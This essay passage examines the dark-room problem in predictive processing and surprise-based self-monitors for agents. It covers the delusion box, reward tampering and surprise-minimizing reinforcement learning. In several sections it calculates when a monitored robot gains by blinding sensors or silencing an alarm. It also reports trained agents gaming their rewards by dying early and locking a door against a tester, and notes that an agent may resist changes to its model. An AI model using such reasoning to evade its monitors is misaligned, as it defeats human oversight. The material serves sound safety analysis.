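The free energy principle concerns H(s | m), the entropy of sensory input given the agent's model, whereas a dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the input alone. Somebody who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised even though there is very little to see. The model m includes an animal's body and senses as well as its brain, and evolution has fitted all of these to a way of life. Some animals are adapted to caves and do live in the dark, but an animal adapted to a richer environment will find the room surprising and leave.

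Hunger is the clearest case. As Sims explains, the brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as glucose levels. Suppose an animal has a built-in expectation, with a width of 1, that its energy reserves will be at 7 out of 10. After a day in the dark, they have dropped to 4, three widths below the expected level. This adds 4.5 nats of surprise, as much as the 3-centimetre sag added for the warehouse robot. The animal can remove this surprise by finding food.

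The animal could also remove the surprise by learning. Klein, quoted in Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." A model that had learned this would predict reserves of 4 after one day and less after two, so the surprise would disappear while the animal starved. Friston's reply therefore works only if the expectation stays at 7 whatever the evidence.

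Sims asks why the brain would not update such an expectation. One possible answer is that evolution has built it into the body, where an individual's learning cannot change it. Sims's example is a cyanobacterium that photosynthesizes by day and fixes nitrogen at night. Chemical signals from photosynthesis can reset its internal clock, but the clock keeps a roughly 24-hour cycle without them. On this view, the expectation was learned through natural selection over many generations, and each bacterium inherits it.

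Thornton raises another difficulty by imagining four camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. MIN1 calculates probabilities from lighting and solid shapes, finds the blob somewhat unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more sharply. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, finds the blob ordinary and does nothing. MIN3 expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. MIN4's model includes football and the usual events in a stadium, so it identifies the blob as a pink elephant and flees. Thornton concludes that the instruction to reduce surprise gives an agent almost no guidance until somebody specifies how the agent assigns probabilities.

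Friston answers that one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that this assumes a job for the robots and a period over which to average. Clark's objection seems right for anyone building a monitor. MIN2 registers very little surprise, so it might well have the lowest average, yet it would fail to detect an elephant on the pitch. A designer who wants to reject MIN2 has to judge it by something other than its surprise.

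### Optimistic predictions

In everyday psychology, a thirsty person drinks because they want to quench their thirst and believe that water will do so. In predictive processing, a single prediction of drinking has to serve as both the desire and the belief. Sun and Firestone ask why the brain would make this prediction true by finding water, when it could remove the error more easily by predicting that it will not drink. A prediction that couldn't be revised would explain the drinking, but people do revise such predictions when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

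Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, summarize a version of this argument by Klein. The prediction that one drinks when thirsty must resist ordinary evidence, because otherwise a long period of thirst would count against it. But the brain must also be able to set the prediction aside when the water is contaminated. It could store exceptions, but it would need a practically endless list that covers situations it has never met. This is one way to understand Klein's broader charge that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable, since a short list of fixed predictions gets people's behavior wrong and a complete list is too long for a brain to use.

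Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that resistance to evidence is a matter of degree. People tend to predict outcomes that are good for them, and the precision of each prediction determines whether they act on it or revise it. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. A hunger striker's ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being full. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and finds that she isn't may turn that goal into an ordinary belief about her ability. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that people favor situations in which they reduce error faster than they expected to. A dark room offers no such progress because it leaves hardly any error to reduce.

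This accounts for thirst better than unrevisable predictions do, but most of the explanation now depends on precision. Something must raise the precision of the right prediction at the right moment. Junker and colleagues object that if the person adjusts precision at will, the explanation assumes the motivation it was meant to account for.

Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. The room satisfies every bodily expectation, yet most people would want to leave. Defenders of the theory could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. But an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that one will get what one wants, so it seems to bring back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

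They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drive people to fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage it. A defender could say the prediction has too little precision to drive action, but that is hard to accept when the person is almost certain of drinking too much.

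Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, propose that the paradox arises mainly from a different assumption, that an agent should have an accurate model of the world. They used a simulated agent based on active inference, a theory derived from the free energy principle in which perception and action both minimize free energy. An inaccurate model can produce sensible behavior. For example, a creature that always predicts bright light will keep moving towards the light instead of settling in a dark room. But the same model would make a poor alarm, because it would register a large error every night whether or not anything was wrong.

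### Curiosity and expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, accept that leaving the room can increase prediction error at first. They argue that an agent has to keep its error low over the long term, which requires it to learn about its surroundings. Such an agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For one future step, Millidge and colleagues write this as

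G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(belief after observing o ‖ belief before)]

E averages over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and p̃(o) is the probability of an observation under a distribution that encodes the agent's goals. The left-hand term is small when the plan leads to preferred observations. The right-hand term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. A more informative plan therefore has a lower G.

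Suppose a vole in a dark burrow thinks there is a 50% chance of food outside, and that one look would show whether there is. It will see food or bare ground if it looks, and darkness if it stays. Its goal distribution gives these three observations probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35.

| Plan | Average −ln p̃(o) | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
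| Look outside | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The vole looks outside only because of the information gain. Without that term, staying would have the lower score. Once it has looked, there is nothing more to learn, so its preferences decide whether it leaves the burrow. If there is food, going out scores 0.60 and the vole leaves to eat. If there is only bare ground, going out scores 2.30 and it stays in the dark. A vole whose goal distribution gave 0.80 to darkness, 0.15 to food and 0.05 to bare ground would not look at all, since staying would score 0.22 and looking 1.75.

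Simulations also suggest that the information term drives exploration. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a simulated rat in an unfamiliar maze. The rat avoided places it had already visited, so it covered the maze efficiently. When the researchers replaced expected free energy with a score that ignored novelty, the rat stopped exploring in this way.

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, three of the letter's four authors, reached a less convenient conclusion in their own paper. Ordinary free energy uses the agent's belief after an observation, whereas the formula for expected free energy uses its belief beforehand. If one keeps the original term and extends it to future observations, the result is a quantity that they call the free energy of the future. The two are related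 by

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

They argue that the free energy of the future is the more natural extension, and show that it discourages exploration, so exploration does not follow simply from minimizing free energy over a longer period. They propose a different objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which does reward exploration. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes a later paper by the letter's four authors, which found that information-seeking exploration emerges only with objectives of this divergence type.

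This is a serious problem for the letter's argument as a reply to the dark-room objection. An agent that minimizes expected free energy can be curious, but its curiosity comes from the choice of objective, not from a general need to avoid surprise.

The problem can also return when an agent's preferences favor predictability. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that, before it has any task, prefers changes that its world model already predicts with confidence. The agent would face the dark-room problem if it followed the usual rule of choosing actions with the lowest expected free energy. The researchers avoid this by changing a scaling parameter so that the agent selects actions likely to improve its model.

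Human behavior is harder to account for. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. Sun and Firestone reply that people also reread poems they know well, though they have little left to learn from them, and that a terminally ill patient may take a trip with no long-term predictive benefit. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. It could be a day or a lifetime, so a defender who chooses the length after the fact can make almost any action fit the theory.

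### Could any behavior count against the theory?

Sun and Firestone compare this flexibility with an old dispute about behaviorism. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains what people do, and said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims were either false or so flexible that they could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the explanation "she left the room because she predicted that she would not stay" has the same weakness.

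Friston accepts part of the charge. In the 2012 conversation, he says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, where fitness and survival are similarly linked. Seth and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle a framework that cannot itself be refuted but is valuable for the testable hypotheses it generates. Klein thinks the principle may avoid the dark-room problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) call predictive processing a universal modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom rather than a unifying theory.

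Van de Cruys and colleagues maintain that the theory does make testable claims. Once a researcher specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, the organism's behavior must follow from the attempt to minimize long-term prediction error. This standard is reasonable but hard to meet for humans, because nobody can list their initial expectations. It is easier to meet for artificial agents, since their developers can write the expectations down before a test and check whether the predicted behavior occurs.

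Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds an objection about speed. If you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room, the standard version of the theory holds that the higher levels of your brain receive only the error in their prediction. If that signal only indicates "wrong", they will need many guesses to arrive at an elephant, and an approaching lion would leave no time for that. If the signal contains the whole difference between the guess and the scene, it needs as much capacity as a signal describing the elephant directly. Klein does not think this trade-off always counts against prediction, since error signals work well in some kinds of motor control and learning. A monitor that reports a single surprise score gives little more information than "wrong", so whoever receives the alarm still has to find out what has happened.

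### Storing beliefs and preferences separately

Junker and colleagues argue that people in the debate have mixed up two theories. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, stubborn predictions of good outcomes drive action, as with the hungry animal that expects to be fed. In preference predictive processing, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, as the vole did.

Standard models of the second kind use three tables of probabilities. Matrix A links each state of the world to the observations it is likely to produce, matrix B describes how states change under each plan, and matrix C contains the outcomes the agent prefers. The agent updates A and B as it learns from observations. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It explores, learns that the next observation will almost certainly be blue,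 and still prefers red. They conclude that A and B work like beliefs and C works like a desire, even if the literature calls the contents of C prior beliefs.

This makes the dark-room problem easy to solve, because the agent can predict darkness perfectly and still prefer something else. But prediction then no longer explains everything, and the theory was attractive mainly because it seemed to. Junker and colleagues say the theory's defenders have to choose between using only belief-like states and explaining all of human action.

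The separation also depends on how C changes. In 2021 simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent learned its preferences from the outcomes it observed most often. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who picks dishes at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must be a favorite. When the simulated agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles, because its preferences had become another record of what usually happened.

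### Unwanted or merely unfamiliar

The distinction matters for a monitor because surprise means a departure from preferred states if the agent's expectations encode what it needs, but unfamiliarity if they encode what usually happens. For the agent in the blue world, another blue observation is completely surprising relative to C but not at all surprising relative to A.

The warehouse robot's learned model and a fixed expectation of a level floor would also set off the alarm in different situations. Once the model has learned how far the floor panel sags, crossing the panel no longer sets off the alarm, though the fixed expectation would still set it off every time. On a new route with a sound floor, the learned model might set off the alarm simply because the surroundings were new, while the fixed expectation would not.

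Friston's reply works only if surprise means departure from preferred states. The hungry animal leaves the dark room because it continues to expect food even when there is none. The self-monitors in the previous section use models trained on whatever the agent has observed, so their alarms measure unfamiliarity. After enough time in a dark room, such a model would predict the darkness almost perfectly. Premise 2 of the argument is then close to true, and an agent under pressure to keep the alarm signal low would have a reason to stay.

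Developers could instead give a monitor fixed expectations about acceptable states. They would then have to decide in advance which states are acceptable, and would lose one advantage of monitoring an agent with its own model, which is that nobody has to list the possible faults. Learning those expectations from experience would avoid this work, but it would not be safe. If the robot acquired its preferences the way the agent that came to seek out obstacles did, and crossed the panel often enough, it would end up preferring a floor that sags.

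## Would an ideal predictor blind its own sensors?

An agent under pressure to keep its surprise low has a reason to stay in a dark room, and it could get the same effect by covering its sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined the extreme case, an ideal agent that can rewrite its observations before they arrive and whose only goal is to predict the next one. They argue that this agent would blind itself. A monitored robot has a different goal, but it can also have a reason to blind itself.

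### One ideal agent with four possible goals

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out how an agent would pursue its goal if its abilities were not limited. The agent treats the world as an unknown computer program that receives actions and produces observations. It begins by giving every possible program some weight. In AIXI, a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler worlds get more. Each observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else.

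To choose an action, the agent considers every future that could follow:

value of an action = Σ p(observation) × value of the resulting history

value of a history = weight × utility + value of the best next action

Ring and Orseau define four agents that differ only in their utility, which is the score for the history up to a given step, and their weight, which determines how much each future step counts.

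| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the latest observation | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, but each counts half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
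| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the initial probability of the whole history | Only the step at the horizon |

The initial probability of a history is the sum of the probabilities that the agent first assigned to the programs that fit it. This sum shrinks as observations rule out programs, so the knowledge-seeking agent does best when its predictions are wrong.

### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. Each action has two parts: one acts on the world, and the other sets how the box changes the world's output before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau use it to represent any shortcut that gives an agent control of its own inputs.

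The reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its belief that the box exists and r its average reward without the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, and not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to display the observations that satisfy its goal sooner than the agent could bring them about without it.

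For the prediction-seeking agent, the argument has three steps:

1. The agent always predicts the most probable observation. If it is wrong, the programs that predicted the true observation held at most half of its belief, so the error rules out at least the other half. Finding a program with initial belief ρ therefore takes about −log₂ ρ errors.
2. All the worlds that contain a box hold more belief together than the true world does alone. The agent therefore needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn exactly how its world works. If the worlds with a box hold 1/16 of the initial belief and the true world holds 2⁻²⁰⁰, the rough figures are 4 errors and 200.
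3. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining belief, the agent programs the box to emit a predictable sequence, such as endless zeros. It then predicts zero and is always right. Real observations might have caused errors, but they no longer reach it.

Ring and Orseau present "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The third step has a gap. A belief above one half ensures that the agent will predict zero, but not that using the box is its best choice. An agent that is 60% sure of the box and already predicts nine observations in ten correctly might do worse by trying it. If we apply the comparison for the reinforcement-learning agent, with r at 0.9, the box is certain to be better only above about 91%. The conclusion still holds because Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent as confident as the argument requires.

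The incentive also depends on how many errors the agent still expects to make. In the example, an agent that had already made its 200 errors would predict the real observations perfectly and gain nothing from the box. The box is useful to a predictor that is still learning, or one whose world is so complex or noisy that it keeps making errors.

Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter the agent's code. Here the predictor faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to avoid danger but gathering information causes prediction errors. The reinforcement-learning agent can avoid this by overwriting only the reward and leaving the rest of the observation intact. A robot that wants a quieter surprise alarm is more like the predictor, because if it lowers its surprise by changing its inputs, it loses the information those inputs would have carried.

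### The agent that seeks surprise

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently. The agent knows what it has programmed the box to emit, so the output cannot rule out any world that contains a box. In the example, the box alone could not reduce the probability of the agent's history below 1/16, while real observations could reduce it towards 2⁻²⁰⁰.

Ring and Orseau state this result only for a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its environment. The agent uses what it knows only to plan. It foresees what each action will reveal, but its utility still measures how much the observations would teach somebody who started out ignorant. Ring and Orseau merely expect an agent that has to learn its environment to end up behaving similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) then proved that the learning agent's behavior becomes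 optimal in the long run for some ways of weighting future steps.

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent cannot fake knowledge because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs. He also conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

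In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent that does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent maximizes expected information gain, the same quantity that made the vole look outside its burrow.

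Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent would be awkward to monitor with a surprise alarm, because it would seek out the observations that set off the alarm. If the alarm halted the agent, it would lose the chance to learn more, so it might have a reason to disconnect the alarm even if it left its sensors uncovered.

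### Hibbard's reply: judge the world, not the observations

Most designers want an agent to do something other than gather knowledge. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to give it other goals without making the delusion box attractive. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states of that model:

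utility = Σ P(state | history, model) × utility of that state

Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner uses a mental model to judge how happy they are, and would avoid a delusion that made the model inaccurate.

Suppose the warehouse robot's utility is 1 if the floor panel is sound and 0 if it is not, and its model gives a 60% chance that the panel is sound. Its expected utility is 0.6. If the robot covers the sensor, the reading becomes constant and contains no information about the floor. A model that has learned what covers do will still give a 60% chance, so the robot gains nothing by covering the sensor, but it could gain by having the panel repaired.

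Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples rather than a general proof, and accepts that it will not work in every environment. Designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the model must then contain something that matches the description. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard adds that the model must be accurate, but argues that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

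This response is much less reassuring when the model also supplies the alarm. The alarm is meant to reveal when the model is wrong, and a utility calculated from a wrong model is wrong too. If the model is certain that the sagging panel is sound, the robot's utility is 1, and only the mismatch with the actual reading indicates a problem. Surprise cannot be moved into the model as the state of the floor can, because it measures how well the model fits an observation from outside.

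Hibbard's method for deciding when the model is ready has a similar weakness. The agent trains with a separate utility function and can switch to its real goal once its predictions are accurate enough. If the training function rewarded accurate predictions, an agent with a delusion box could pass this test by setting its observations to zero and predicting zeros.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied Hibbard's proposal further in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor might store it as (0.1, 0.9), so retraining could reverse the reward even though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that anticipates such changes may have a reason to preserve its current model.

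Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that has no reason to influence its future models if its reward function is fixed and its model is "private", meaning the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A self-monitor breaks the privacy condition. When high surprise cuts power to the robot's wheels, the model's output changes the world other than through the agent's actions, so the robot may gain from changing what the model predicts. Their result therefore does not cover an agent whose own model can stop it.

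### When silencing the alarm pays

Correct prediction is the goal of the prediction-seeking agent, but it is only a constraint on a monitored agent such as the warehouse robot. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has a reason to cause an event as a means to something else when it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Silencing an alarm can meet both conditions.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10, and there is a 0.3 probability that an alarm will end it with a value of 0. Carrying on as normal has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A more predictable route that never triggers the alarm and is worth 8 would be better. Blinding the sensor and taking the original route would also be better than carrying on as normal, as long as blinding reduces the value by less than 3. If both options are available, blinding is the best choice only when it reduces the value by less than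 2, because it has to beat the 8 from the predictable route.

More generally, let V be the value of finishing, A the value left after an alarm and p the probability of an alarm. Assume for now that blinding the sensor has no effect on whether the robot finishes. Then

blinding beats carrying on when its cost < p × (V − A)

The table changes one part of the example at a time. The predictable route is still worth 8 and still causes no alarms.

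| Situation | Value of carrying on | Blinding beats carrying on if it costs | Predictable route beats carrying on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm ends the delivery at 0 | 7 | Less than 3 | Yes |
| The alarm delays the delivery, which is then worth 6 | 8.8 | Less than 1.2 | No |
| The alarm ends the delivery, but its probability is 0.1 | 9 | Less than 1 | No |
| Half of all alarms warn of a fall that would cost the robot 20 | 7 | Never | Yes |

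In the last row, a blinded robot would finish safely with probability 0.85 and fall with probability 0.15. Its expected value would be 8.5 − 3 = 5.5, less than the 7 it would expect with a working alarm, even with no penalty for blinding. So the robot has its own reason to keep the alarm working, provided that its reward includes the harm and enough of the alarms are genuine. With a loss of 20 for a fall and no penalty for blinding, blinding becomes worthwhile once fewer than a third of alarms are genuine, so false alarms can give the robot a reason to silence the genuine ones as well.

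A robot that blinds a sensor also loses the information it provides. If the robot also steers by the floor sensor, and steering without it reduces the value of the delivery from 10 to 6, the robot loses 4 by blinding it, which is more than it gains. This loss doesn't protect a separate safety sensor that the robot doesn't steer by and can cover at a loss of 0.5. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about rewards. Sharing observations between the agent and the reward function discourages tampering, and using different observations removes that discouragement. Designers who add a dedicated sensor to make the monitor more independent should therefore also make it hard for the robot to reach.

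*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can manipulate the measurement of their reward. Suppose the agent can do this in every state, manipulation always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. Then manipulating now is better than working now by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. Most real alarms would not satisfy all three conditions. For example, covering a sensor may take effort, or leave the robot unable to avoid a fall that ends its work for good.

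The delivery example depends on three further assumptions. First, the agent plans ahead, because it compares the options before anything has gone wrong. Second, it models the alarm. Hong's simulated robots had never experienced an alarm that ended a task, and an agent in that position would value the delivery at 10 and have no reason to take a detour. Third, it can cover its sensors or move to a place where their readings stay constant. Without this ability, it can still choose the predictable route.

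Trial-and-error training can produce the same behavior without the first two assumptions, as in the earlier example of the loose cardboard flap.

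## Do trained agents seek out predictable states?

No computer could run the ideal agents in the previous section, but researchers have trained real agents to keep their surprise low. In SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth and colleagues rewarded agents only for low surprise. Their experiments and later ones show how agents behave when they are rewarded directly for predictability. These experiments did not test the weaker incentive created by an alarm that only interrupts an agent pursuing some other goal.

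### Rewarding familiar states

SMiRL dates from 2019, and a final version appeared in 2021. At each step the agent receives

reward = ln p(new state), where p comes from a model of the states seen so far in the episode

The model is simple. In Tetris, it records how often a block has occupied each square of the board. For a simulated robot, it fits a separate Gaussian to each joint angle and velocity. The algorithm refits the model after every step to include the new state, and the basic version starts a new model each episode.

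This model ignores the agent's actions and the order of events, unlike the world models that serve as monitors. It measures how common a state has been, not whether the state was foreseeable. A robot that opens a door and sees the hallway it expected still gets a low reward if it has not been in that hallway during the episode.

Because the model keeps changing, the same state can earn different rewards at different times. The policy therefore receives the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far. This lets it learn which states will make later ones less surprising.

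Suppose the warehouse robot is in a busy aisle, where it sees one of four equally likely scenes at each step. After eight steps it has seen each scene twice. A closet next to it has a view that never changes. The model counts how often each of the five scenes has occurred and adds one to every count, so that no scene has a probability of zero. Each aisle scene then has a probability of 3/13 and a surprise of 1.47 nats, while the closet scene has a probability of 1/13 and a surprise of 2.56 nats.

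The closet is more surprising at first, but every step there makes it more familiar. The robot's surprise there falls to 1.95, 1.61 and then 1.39 nats, while in the aisle it stays near 1.47. After nine steps, the robot's total surprise is 12.6 nats in the closet, compared with about 13.2 in the aisle, and the difference keeps growing. If the episode had only three steps left, the robot would accumulate less surprise by staying in the aisle.

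### Tetris, fireballs and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where things go wrong unless the agent acts. On a 4-by-10 Tetris board, pieces keep arriving, and the agent can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. After 3,000 epochs (rounds of training), it played almost perfectly and no longer died. It did about as well as an agent that lost reward for every death. Two curiosity-driven agents, which earned reward for novelty, made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

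In two scenarios from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs at the agent. Explosions were unusual sights, and the agent learned to dodge the fireballs. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid that slid towards a cliff, stood on a moving treadmill, or balanced on a pedestal while objects hit it. On average over 12 training runs, the surprise reward reduced falls in all three tasks. At the cliff, the humanoid braced itself against the ground, while curiosity-driven versions jumped off.

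The haunted-house task tested whether an agent would accept more surprise early to have less later. Enemies chased it through hallways, and it could escape into a safe room through doors whose positions changed every episode. The trained agent searched for the doors, which raised its surprise at first and lowered it for the rest of the episode, as the closet does for the robot. The agent learned to reach the safe room only after the researchers supplemented the surprise reward with a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been.

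Developers can also start the model with states they choose. When Berseth and colleagues filled it with pictures of a checkerboard, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to match. In a walking task, starting the model with eight recordings of walking helped the humanoid learn faster and fall less often. Surprise then partly measures how far the agent is from what the developers want, as in Friston's reply to the dark-room problem. But the model still learns during the episode, so an unwanted state that lasts long enough also becomes familiar.

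### Dying early to stay unsurprised

An appendix to the paper describes easier ways that the agents found to avoid surprise. In VizDoom, they learned to die as soon as possible because this returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent ended games early by quickly piling pieces into one tower. To discourage this, the researchers emptied the board after each loss but continued the episode and kept the model's record of earlier states.

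In Tetris, the agent also has a more basic reason to lose early. Its reward is a sum of log probabilities, which is never positive, so each extra step can only lower the total, and the agent does best by ending the game as soon as possible.

This fits the earlier definition of gaming, because the agent scored well on surprise while getting worse at survival, the skill the researchers wanted it to learn. Much of the good play therefore depended on the researchers noticing and removing the shortcut. The humanoid results were more robust. In fixed-length episodes, the agents still fell less at the cliff and on the pedestal, though they were hard to train on the treadmill.

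### When low surprise takes skill

Berseth and colleagues distinguish unstable environments, which become disordered on their own, from stable ones, where little happens unless the agent causes it. To tell the two kinds apart, they compared the entropy of the states visited by a random agent, a novelty-seeking agent and a surprise-minimizing agent.

relative entropy gap = (novelty-seeking − random) + (surprise-minimizing − random)

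A negative gap indicates an unstable environment. Random behavior there already produces nearly as much variety as an agent can, but an agent that tries to reduce variety can bring it much lower. The table gives the results for four games.

| Game | Random | Novelty-seeking | Surprise-minimizing | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
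| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | +14.3 |

In Berzerk, the trained agent's entropy was barely lower than the random agent's, so there was little surprise to remove. The paper's figures for a few other games are inconsistent, but not by enough to change which agent had the lower entropy in any game.

The gap measures how much surprise an agent can remove, but not how much skill that takes. In a noisy building with a quiet closet near the entrance, the gap could be strongly negative even though the agent only has to walk through one door. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that a surprise-minimizing agent will learn anything useful.

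### Facing the wall and locking the door

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested SMiRL in simulated buildings where some rooms were empty and others contained lights that changed color at random. The agent saw only a small area around itself. It explored little of the building because it stayed in empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

The researchers explain this with a formula that holds when no two places can produce the same observation:

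entropy of observations = average entropy of what each place shows + entropy of where the agent is

An agent can minimize both terms by going to the place with the least varied view, such as facing a wall, and staying there. In a similar building with a switch that stopped the lights from changing, an agent trained with SMiRL learned to press the switch. The reward does not distinguish between these behaviors because both lower surprise, even though only pressing the switch changes the room. For a monitored robot, facing the wall would be like covering the floor sensor.

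Fickinger and colleagues then had two opposing policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earned reward for low surprise, and the Explore policy for putting Control in surprising situations. In one test, the agent started in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. Control acted for 32 steps, Explore for the next 32, and Control for the last 32.

1. Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room.
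2. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and get as far from the door as possible. Only the second half of Control's turn counted towards the rewards, and Control could not get back in time.
3. Control learned to use its first turn to enter the dark room and lock the door, which made it harder for Explore to take the agent back.

Control first learned to leave a surprising place, and later learned to prevent its own return. It learned this because another policy, Explore, kept disturbing it, whereas SMiRL alone had no such opponent. But a developer who tests an agent by exposing it to unfamiliar conditions has a role somewhat like Explore's, so an agent rewarded for low surprise might learn to obstruct those tests.

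Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times and compared the best three runs, so their comparisons show what each method can do at its best. SMiRL agents did well in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, but hid from enemies in other games. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a surprise-minimizing agent scored zero in Freeway. Results in the same game can therefore depend on how researchers implement the reward.

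### Agents held by random noise

Curiosity-driven agents can fail in the opposite way, by seeking out unpredictable states. If an agent earns reward for prediction error, a screen of random static will keep rewarding it, because the agent can never learn to predict the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes it to rewards that count both uncertainty the agent could reduce by learning and randomness it could not.

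Even a perfect model does not solve the problem. If a light is red or green with equal probability, an agent that knows this still has 0.69 nats of surprise at each step. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that rewards based on surprise continue to favor such a display after the agent has nothing left to learn from it, no matter how much weight the agent gives to the future.

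Fickinger and colleagues calculate how strong the attraction can be. For an ideal agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations,

share of time in room i = e^(hᵢ) / Σ e^(hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the entropy of what room i shows. Suppose a building has three unchanging rooms and one with ten independent red-or-green lights. The noisy room has an entropy of 6.93 nats, and e^6.93 is 1,024, so the agent would spend 1,024/1,027 of its time there, or 99.7%.

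### Choosing between more surprise and less

Since each objective fails where the other works, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between them before each episode. It favors whichever choice has produced the larger value of

|entropy at the end of the episode − entropy for a random agent| / entropy for a random agent

Tests of the adaptive agent used a maze with one exit and a field of randomly moving butterflies. A pure surprise minimizer stood still in the maze but caught butterflies, because a caught butterfly no longer flies unpredictably. The minimizer also solved Tetris, as SMiRL had. A surprise maximizer found the maze exit but avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to reduce it in Tetris and on a large butterfly field.

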